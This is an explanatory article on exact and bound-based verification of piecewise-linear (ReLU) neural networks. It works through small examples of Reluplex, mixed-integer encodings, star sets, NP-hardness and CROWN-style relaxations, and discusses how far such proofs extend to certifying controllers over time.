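# How far exact verification of piecewise-linear neural networks scales toward certifying agent behaviour

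## What it means to prove something about a neural network controller

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network's output for every input in a chosen set, not just the inputs someone has tested. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's beginnings to networks that served as controllers in autonomous systems. The usual first example is still ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A controller, or policy, is a network that maps the observed state of a system to an action, such as turning left or braking. Guarantees are important when a wrong action can wreck a machine or kill someone, and for one common class of networks a computer can in principle give an exact guarantee. It is much less clear how far such guarantees extend, since a proof about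 one decision by a small network establishes far less than a proof about an agent's behaviour over a whole day.

### ReLU networks

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually omits this function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a verifier analyses a known, deterministic function.

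The graph of a single unit with one input, ReLU(x), has two straight pieces, one flat to the left of zero and one with slope 1 to the right. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an influential early solver, uses a two-unit example that amounts to ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is subtracted to give x. The two bends cancel, so the output equals the input everywhere. If the units were added instead of subtracted, the network would compute |x|, whose graph is a V with its corner at zero.

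Larger networks have more pieces, but each piece is still linear. A weighted sum of piecewise-linear functions is piecewise linear, and so is one such function fed into another. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses these two facts to show that every ReLU network is a continuous piecewise-linear function. (Each piece is strictly affine, meaning linear plus a constant, but the literature calls both "linear".) Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that any piecewise-linear function of n inputs can be computed by a ReLU network with a depth of at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1. A general method for ReLU networks must therefore handle every function of this kind, however jagged.

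What makes exact reasoning possible is the activation pattern, the record of which units are on (positive before the ReLU) and which are off for a given input. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, write a network with one hidden layer as

y = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For a fixed D nothing nonlinear remains. The inputs that share a pattern also form a simple shape: each unit contributes one linear inequality, and together the inequalities cut out a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Deeper networks behave the same way, with one such matrix per hidden layer. In the |x| network, positive inputs give the pattern (on, off) and negative inputs give (off, on). The pattern (on, on) never occurs, since x and −x cannot both be positive.

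Within one pattern, a question about the network is a question about linear functions on a polytope, which computers have routinely answered for decades. The difficulty is that n units have 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, though far fewer usually occur. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) bounded the average number for networks with random weights. Their rule of thumb for n units and d inputs is nᵈ/d! patterns, and in their experiments training did not change the count much. For 300 units and five inputs, the rule gives about 20 billion patterns, compared with roughly 10⁹⁰ conceivable ones. That is still too many to check one by one.

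### Queries and verdicts

A verification problem, or query, consists of a network f, a set X of inputs, and a condition on the outputs, which one can write as a set Y of acceptable outputs. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the standard survey, state it as an implication: if x lies in X, then f(x) lies in Y. In practice X is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Here is a query of this kind on a network with two hidden units:

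- inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- output y = h₁ + h₂
- query: is y at most 2.5 for every input?

Evaluating the network at a single point is easy. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.2, the hidden units output 0.3 and 0.7, so y = 1. But the query covers the whole square, which contains infinitely many points, and the formula for y changes from one part of the square to another.

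A query can end in three ways. It is *proved* if the solver establishes that the condition holds for every input in X, and *refuted* if the solver finds a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. It is *undecided* if the solver runs out of time or precision first. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but there is no similarly simple check for a proof. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the condition is that the output always stays below 10. The input (2, −1) produces hidden values 11 and −5, the ReLUs turn these into 11 and 0, and the output is 11, which refutes the condition.

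The terms SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT can be misleading because many papers, including Corsi and colleagues' and more recently *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), phrase the query as a search for an input in X whose output lands in a forbidden region. SAT then means that a violation exists and the safety property is refuted, while UNSAT means that the network is proved safe on X.

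A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier is *complete*, or exact, if it also decides every query in its class, given enough time. An *incomplete* verifier is sound but may stop undecided, typically because it computes a set that contains all the true outputs and some impossible ones. Corsi and colleagues show a small network whose output, by a quick calculation of this sort, must lie between −5 and 9. This proves that the output is never above 10 but leaves open whether it is always below 5, because the values between 5 and 9 may be artefacts of the approximation.

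Complete and incomplete verifiers are mostly used together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work in one leading tool. The tool first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries a fast incomplete bound. If both fail, it starts a complete procedure, which divides the input set into smaller and smaller parts. This last stage runs under a time limit, but a complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every query only if its time is unlimited. Because the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed, complete verifiers do return "undecided" on hard queries.

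### Why testing many inputs is not enough

An alternative to proof is to run the network on many inputs and look for failures. If each random test has probability r of revealing a fault, N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, a formula that *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies to randomly tested models of games. A million random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a million, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about three million tests. That would be good enough for some products, but an aircraft or a robot that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in a little over a day.

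A controller's actions determine which states come next, so its inputs are not random and may come from a region that the tests hardly covered. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes an especially difficult case, in which a planner optimises against a flawed model and the optimisation steers it towards the flaw.

Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of reinforcement-learning agents (agents that learn by trial and error from a reward) on a grid game and a robot navigation task. They found that inputs that trigger bad decisions can cluster in small parts of the input space, where a standard evaluation is unlikely to hit them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) had already argued that ordinary evaluation of such agents is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It proposed actively searching for failures instead of sampling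 at random.

Smarter search helps a lot, but however long it runs, finding no failure does not prove that none exists. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs but correct answers at the inputs a gradient-based attack tried. They then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could find, leaving 206 known counterexamples in 26 networks, all missed by the search methods in common use. Because the networks are artificial, the result does not show how common such failures are in ordinary ones.

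Testing on a regular grid of points doesn't prove a property either, unless there is also a guaranteed limit on how much the output can change between neighbouring points. Computing that limit is already verification. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with a hundred values for each of five inputs has ten billion points.

Testing is still useful because a single failed test disproves a property. Tests also run on the software that will control the aircraft or car, whereas most proofs are about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers.

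### From one decision to a closed loop

So far the network has answered isolated questions. A controller's answers have consequences. Engineers call the system under control the *plant*, whether it is a refinery or a car, and describe it by equations of motion or a transition rule. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the next state is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where f now stands for the plant and uₜ is the action at step t. If the action comes from a controller π, then uₜ = π(xₜ), and substitution gives

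xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

This is the *closed loop*, controller and plant running together. The *horizon* of a claim is the number of control steps it covers.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the controller picks a deceleration of up to 8 m/s². In each step, the distance shrinks by 0.1v and the speed drops by 0.1 times the deceleration, until the car stops. Claims about this controller have three levels of strength, depending on how much of the future they cover.

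The weakest claim is that *one decision is right for every state in a region*. For example, the network might be proved to output full braking at any distance under 10 metres and any speed up to 20 m/s. This is an ordinary query about the network alone and doesn't involve the plant. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. For every sensor reading within a small error of the true one, the score for "forward" must stay below the higher of the scores for "left" and "right". Standard verifiers can handle such queries without modification, and Marzari and colleagues consider these verifiers the most mature tools available for controllers. But the car can still crash even if the claim about its braking is true. It needs 26 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed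 it will hit the wall if the controller starts braking only within 10 metres.

A stronger claim is that *nothing bad happens within T steps*, from any starting state in a given set. This depends on the plant as well as on every decision the network makes along the way. A solver can chain T copies of the network together with the plant's equations in between, or it can compute, at each step, a set that is sure to contain every state the car could be in. Both methods get harder as T grows. The computed sets also tend to become looser with the horizon, as Marzari and colleagues point out, until they overlap the wall even if the car would never hit it. The claim also doesn't cover anything after step T. If the car starts 60 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, a controller that never brakes satisfies the claim for T = 50, because the car has travelled only 50 metres by then, but the car crashes at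 step 60.

The strongest claim is that *nothing bad ever happens*. Checking longer and longer horizons does not in general prove this, because each horizon is finite. The usual approach is to find a certificate function, a function of the state whose behaviour over a single step is enough to prove the claim for all time. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which acts like stored energy that only decreases. If V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) throughout a suitable region around the target state, then the closed loop cannot return to higher values of V. Barrier functions similarly show that the system stays inside a safe set. A verifier can check the one-step condition as a query, but somebody has to find the function first, and the query now contains the network, the plant and the certificate.

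A claim, however strong, holds only for the input set and plant model it specifies. In the two-unit network above, let x₁ range up to 1.3 instead of 1. The point (1.3, 0) then gives y = 2.6, which refutes the bound of 2.5 on the larger set but does not change the answer for the original square. Similarly, on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A proof that it is safe to start braking at 30 metres on a dry road would still be correct, but it would not apply to the wet road. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume dynamics that are known or closely approximated, and real systems drift away from their models. The plant model can include some of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues add a disturbance term wₜ to the equations and require the property to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. This makes the query harder,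 and the stated size is another assumption that only measurement of the real system can support.

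## Exact solving by cases on each ReLU

For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU network is linear, and each unit adds one linear inequality. These inequalities, the limits on the network's inputs and the condition on its output form a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities, usually with a linear quantity to maximise. Solvers routinely handle linear programs with many thousands of variables, so an exact verifier can check the patterns one by one. The property holds for every input if no pattern contains a violation; otherwise, the solver returns an input that breaks the condition.

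### The example network, pattern by pattern

The two-unit network from the previous section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The query is whether y is at most 2.5 everywhere. All four active/inactive patterns of the two units occur, and each covers a triangular quarter of the input square.

| Pattern (unit 1, unit 2) | Inputs that produce it | Formula for y | Largest y |
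|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 2x₁ | 2, wherever x₁ = 1 |
| on, off | −x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off, on | x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which is below the limit of 2.5, so the property holds. If the limit were 1.5, the first linear program would return a counterexample such as (1, 0), and the solver could stop there.

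Checking every pattern is feasible for two units but not for a few dozen. Katz and colleagues point out that a general-purpose solver may have to check all 2ⁿ cases for n units when each ReLU is encoded as an either-or condition, and that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Exact methods for larger networks still split into cases, but they try to rule out many patterns at once.

### Reluplex and Marabou: repair first, split later

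Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate some variable's upper or lower limit. It repairs one violated limit at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations still hold. It ends when every limit holds, or when a variable is outside its limits and no adjustment can bring it back, which shows that no solution exists.

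Katz and colleagues gave each unit two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and allowed the rule h = max(0, z) to be broken temporarily too. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which copies its input, and search for an x between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the equation for the output then pushes h₁ up to 0.5.
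2. The first unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
3. Since z₁ must equal x, x also becomes 0.5. Since z₂ must equal −x, z₂ becomes −0.5.
4. The second unit's output is still 0, the correct value for an input of −0.5. Everything holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

The solver never had to decide whether a unit was on or off. Repairs can also cycle, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each unit. After five repairs to the same unit, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits the query into a case with z ≤ 0 and a case with z ≥ 0.

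Suppose the solver searches the two-input example for a violation, an input with y above 2.5, and splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals h₂, which cannot exceed 2 because x₁ − x₂ cannot, so the solver closes the case without splitting on the second unit. If the first unit is on, the solver splits on the second, which gives y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂, and neither reaches 2.5. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, closing a case after ten splits with 290 units still undecided can rule out 2²⁹⁰ patterns at once.

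Each split also tightens the limits on other variables, which often fixes further units as on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10 per cent of the units, these deductions settled all the rest. When a contradiction appears, the solver traces it to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three at once.

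The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex needed only a minute fraction of that number of splits to prove one property on 41 of the networks. It made about 1.5 million splits in total, or 37,000 per network, and the deepest nesting averaged 47. Some of these proofs still took hours.

Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the trial values break the ReLU rules and tries to reduce this total to zero, at which point the trial values are a solution. If it has to split into cases, it picks the unit with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also recomputes bounds for the whole network each time it enters a new case.

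Some of the progress came from engineering. Marabou now expresses a split by changing a variable's limits, without adding an equation. Wu and colleagues measured that this more than halved the running time of the simplex part. The new version was at least ten times faster than an early one on 263 of 745 queries from four applications, and its median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

### Mixed-integer programming: one switch per unstable unit

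A different approach hands the entire query to a general optimiser. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 can serve as a unit's on-off switch. Suppose the solver knows that the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities then reproduce h = max(0, z) exactly:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

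With a = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. Optimisers call this a big-M encoding because a large constant M traditionally takes the place of l and u. A unit needs a switch only if it is unstable, meaning that the known bounds allow z to be either positive or negative. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0 it is always off, so in both cases one linear equation replaces the switch.

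The optimiser uses a method called branch and bound. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program whose maximum can be higher than the true one but never lower. If this maximum meets the condition, the property is proved. Otherwise the optimiser splits the query into two cases, setting one switch to 0 in the first and to 1 in the second, and repeats the calculation in each.

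Any valid values of l and u give the same final answer, but they greatly affect how much work the optimiser has to do. In the two-input example, both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. With these bounds, the first linear program gives a maximum of 3, which is too high to prove the limit of 2.5, and three cases finish the proof. With the valid but loose bounds −100 and 100, the first maximum is 101. Turning the first unit off still leaves a maximum of 51, so the optimiser has to go through all four patterns.

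*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured the effect on image classifiers. It checked whether any small change to the pixels of a given image could change the predicted label. For each unit, the verifier first computes quick bounds by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions from the previous layer. It solves a linear program for tighter bounds only if the quick ones don't settle the sign of the unit's input.

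A query on a digit classifier with 4,804 units took 3.5 seconds on average. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing bounds, but the final solving step also rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds. In another test, they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the small set in the query, and the solving step took 56 seconds.

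They also found that the number of unstable units predicts the computation needed much better than the total number of units does. The figures below are averages per test image, all for the same size of pixel change.

| Digit classifier | ReLU units | Unstable units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
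| Small convolutional, trained on attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained on attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, trained with a different provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, and only their training differs. The slowest network in the table is nearly a hundred times smaller than the largest. (Cost also depended on how many wrong labels quick bounds could rule out, and for the slowest network they ruled out none.)

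Tjeng and colleagues reported verifying digit classifiers two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments. Their largest network had 107,496 units, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on 0.31 per cent of the images. However, that network misclassified 73 per cent of the unaltered test images.

Exact solving also showed that attacks can miss many errors. For a digit classifier under large pixel changes, a strong gradient-based attack found an error rate of 39 per cent, but the exact rate was 49 per cent.

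The four inequalities are the best possible description of a single unit if nothing is known except the range of z. But z is a weighted sum of other variables that have their own limits. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) uses these limits to derive strictly tighter encodings, which cut solving times substantially on image networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), alpha-beta-CROWN still applies a mixed-integer encoding with tight bounds to smaller networks. Marabou offers one as an option because Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and Marabou's own search tend to succeed on different queries.

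### Star sets: pushing the whole input set through the network

Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding search for a single bad input. Tools such as NNV and nnenum instead compute the network's entire set of possible outputs by applying the network's operations to the input set one at a time.

In the two-input example, the first layer's weights turn the square into a diamond in the (z₁, z₂) plane with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The first ReLU changes slope at z₁ = 0, so the tool cuts the diamond in two along that line. The right half is unchanged. The left half, where the unit is off, collapses onto the line because every negative z₁ becomes 0. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes this step as a projection to zero in one dimension. The tool handles the second ReLU in the same way, cutting both pieces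 along z₂ = 0, which leaves a triangle, two line segments and a point. Adding the two coordinates gives outputs from 0 to 2 for the triangle and each segment, and 0 for the point.

Each final set corresponds to one activation pattern, so the tool again enumerates patterns, but only those that occur. If a set lies entirely on one side of zero for some unit, the tool doesn't cut it for that unit.

The method is practical only if every operation on the sets takes little computation. Storing a polytope as a list of inequalities makes cutting easy, but multiplying it by a weight matrix then takes a lot of computation. A star set avoids this problem by storing a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope P, which together represent all points c + Gα with α in P. A layer with weights W and biases b changes c to Wc + b and G to WG, but does not change P. A cut adds one inequality to P. The tool checks whether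 a cut is necessary by solving at most two linear programs, for the smallest and largest values of the unit's input.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared verification methods on two safety properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The version that used ordinary polyhedra timed out on most networks. The exact star version finished on all of them, and was 20 to 25 times faster than Reluplex and 14 to 18 times faster than the then-current version of Marabou. ReluVal, which bounds the outputs and refines the bounds where necessary, was faster still, so verifying these two properties did not require computing the exact output set.

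Because P still describes the original inputs, NNV can use exact sets to work backwards from the unsafe outputs to every input that causes them. With a limit of 1.5 in the two-input example, it would return three regions, one of which is all points of the first pattern with x₁ above 0.75. An engineer can then see whether a fault covers a small or large part of the input space, which a single counterexample cannot show.

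The weakness is that each cut can double the number of sets. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends star sets to image networks, proposes an approximate version to control this growth. The exact tools now use such approximations too. NNV's 2024 competition entry runs exact analysis last, after a search for counterexamples and two rounds of approximation, according to its team's description, reproduced in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). The nnenum team credits several levels of approximation for its tool's speed.

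### Why some queries must be hard

All these methods can take exponentially long, and there is strong reason to think that no method will always avoid this. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would solve them all. In neural network verification, a "yes" answer means that a violation exists.

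The standard argument translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (A or B or not C), and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, known as gadgets, can then do the logic:

- *Not:* 1 − x.
- *Or:* 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)), which is 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
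- *And:* the sum of the clause outputs, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

The network's inputs are real numbers, however, and fractions would allow cheating: with p, q and r all at one third, the "or" gadget already outputs 1. Katz and colleagues added a gadget that was supposed to confine each input to values very near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it does not, since an input of 0.5 also passes the test. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired their version separately.)

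Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. They used the activation pattern as the witness for a violation, because nobody had shown that a violating input can always be written with few enough digits to check quickly. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU unit, and a linear program can check it. Their proof also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLU units, however many inputs the network has.

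Restricting the networks hardly helps. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange constructed a network with one hidden layer, one output and 2n + m units:

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − (pⱼ + qⱼ + rⱼ)),

where pⱼ, qⱼ and rⱼ are the three terms of clause j, each either some xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second is zero only if every clause is true. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution, and a verifier that can settle whether y always stays below n/2 can solve 3-SAT. In a further construction, with more layers, the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. An extended version of the work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks in which every hidden unit is a ReLU. The yearly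 verification competition even has a test set, SAT ReLU, that consists of translated logic formulas.

None of this proves that verification takes exponential time. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm answers every such query. Most complexity theorists believe P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

Exact verification is easier when a network has few inputs. For a network of size n with ℓ layers and d inputs, simple enumeration takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor. This is polynomial when the depth and number of inputs are fixed, though the exponent soon becomes very large as they grow. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This widely used conjecture implies that no algorithm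 solves 3-SAT in much less than exponential time.

### How many cases occur in practice

A worst-case result concerns the hardest networks anyone could build, and a deep network can have very many linear pieces. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of pieces doubles, so ten such layers, with only 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces from a single input. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved more generally, in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, that the maximum number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

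Hanin and Rolnick found nothing like this in the networks they trained, where the number of patterns stayed close to the nᵈ/d! typical of random weights. Under that rule, doubling the units of a network with five inputs multiplies the number of patterns by 32, while the number of conceivable patterns, 2ⁿ, is squared. But for 784 input pixels and 4,804 units, the rule gives a number with more than 900 digits, far too many patterns to check one by one. Tjeng and colleagues could still verify a network of that size in seconds, because each query covered only a tiny box around one image, in which an average of 121 units were unstable.

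A solver can complete a proof without checking every pattern inside the query's input set, because closing a case early settles all the patterns within it. How early it can do so depends on the network, the property and the solver. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran five complete verifiers on 2,500 robustness queries about ReLU digit classifiers, using ordinary processors and default settings. Of these queries, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier and only 42 by all five. One weak verifier is enough to make the second number low, but König's wider analysis also found that the best verifiers complement one another, each solving queries on which others fail. A timeout from one exact solver is therefore weak evidence that a query is intrinsically hard.

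## Bounding the outputs and splitting only where needed

To close a case early, an exact solver needs bounds on the network's output that are quick to compute and close to the true range. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 verification competition, relies on such bounds and splits a query into cases only where they are too loose to settle it. The alpha and beta in its name stand for two groups of numbers it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

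### Bounds without splitting

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. In the two-unit example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, each unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, so its output h lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The query is whether y is at most 2.5, and an upper bound of 4 does not settle it, even though the true maximum is 2. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it does not track that the units share the same inputs.

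A verifier can keep that record by describing each ReLU with linear inequalities in z. Such a description is called a relaxation: it permits everything the ReLU can do, and usually some things it cannot. The most common one, for an unstable unit whose input lies between l and u, has three parts:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the usual name is the triangle relaxation. It is also what remains of the mixed-integer encoding when the on-off switch may take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for both units gives

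y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ has cancelled out, and the bound has dropped from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −lu/(u − l), which is 1 here.

A linear program finds the tightest bound the triangles allow, but solving one for every unit of a large network takes a long time. Two faster methods bound each ReLU with one line above it and one below.

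A *zonotope* method makes the two lines parallel. In the example, z/2 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1, or equivalently h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is an unknown error between −1 and 1. Every quantity in the network is then a weighted sum of the inputs and the error terms, and the tool can compute these sums layer by layer with matrix multiplication. The output is y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which lies between −1 and 3.

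CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, works backwards from the output and lets the two lines have different slopes. To find an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, here y = h₁ + h₂.
2. Replace each h that has a positive weight with the line above the ReLU, and each h that has a negative weight with the line below it.
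3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If these are themselves ReLU units, go back to step 2.
4. When only the network's inputs remain, set each one to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest.

The limits l and u for a hidden unit come from the same procedure, with that unit treated as the output. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as finding a gradient during training. In 2018, CROWN could already produce a guarantee for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

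The ReLU's lower bound h ≥ αz holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the query. In the example, y is at least (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂, and the smallest value of this expression over the square is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of 1 give a bound of −2, slopes of ½ give −1, as the zonotope did, and slopes of 0 give 0, which is the exact minimum of y.

| Method | What it allows for one unit with −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 | Resulting range of y |
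|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | z/2 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Triangle | max(0, z) ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1 | 0 to 3 |
| CROWN | αz ≤ h ≤ z/2 + 1 | −2α to 3, with both slopes equal to α |
| Exact | h = max(0, z) | 0 to 2 |

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed tuning the slopes by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time and the result is still sound. The tuned bounds can be tighter than those of a linear program with triangles, because the program keeps the limits l and u of every hidden unit fixed, while tuning α-CROWN's slopes in early layers also improves the limits in later ones.

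In the example, suppose a third unit took y as its input. With slopes of ½, its input would appear to range from −1 to 3, and the verifier would have to relax the unit with a triangle. With slopes of 0, the range is 0 to 3, so the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. A linear program set up with the first range would keep the unnecessary triangle. It cannot adjust the range, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

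### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

None of these methods lowers the upper bound below 3. Adjusting the slopes doesn't help because the upper bound uses only the line above each ReLU. At the input (1, 0), each unit outputs 1, but the triangle allows outputs up to 1.5. When only a ReLU's input range is known, the triangle is its tightest convex relaxation, so no other relaxation of this kind can tighten the bound.

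Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers shares this limit, including some derived in quite different ways. To measure how much the limit mattered, they computed the best possible bounds of this kind for each network by solving linear programs for every hidden unit and for the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

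One test used digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. It bounded the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some small change to the pixels. For a network trained on attacked images, an attack found an error of 16 per cent at one size of change. An exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that the true figure was between 16 and 34 per cent, but the best relaxation guaranteed only that it was below 62 per cent. So at least 27 percentage points of the gap between the attack's figure and the best relaxation's bound came from the relaxation itself. A faster method of the same family gave a bound of 71 per cent, so the enormous extra computation needed for the best relaxation closed only a small part of the gap.

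The result was quite different for a network of the same shape trained with a relaxation-based bound. Its exact error was 14.5 per cent, and the best relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 17.2 per cent. The limit is therefore a serious problem mainly for networks not trained with verification in mind.

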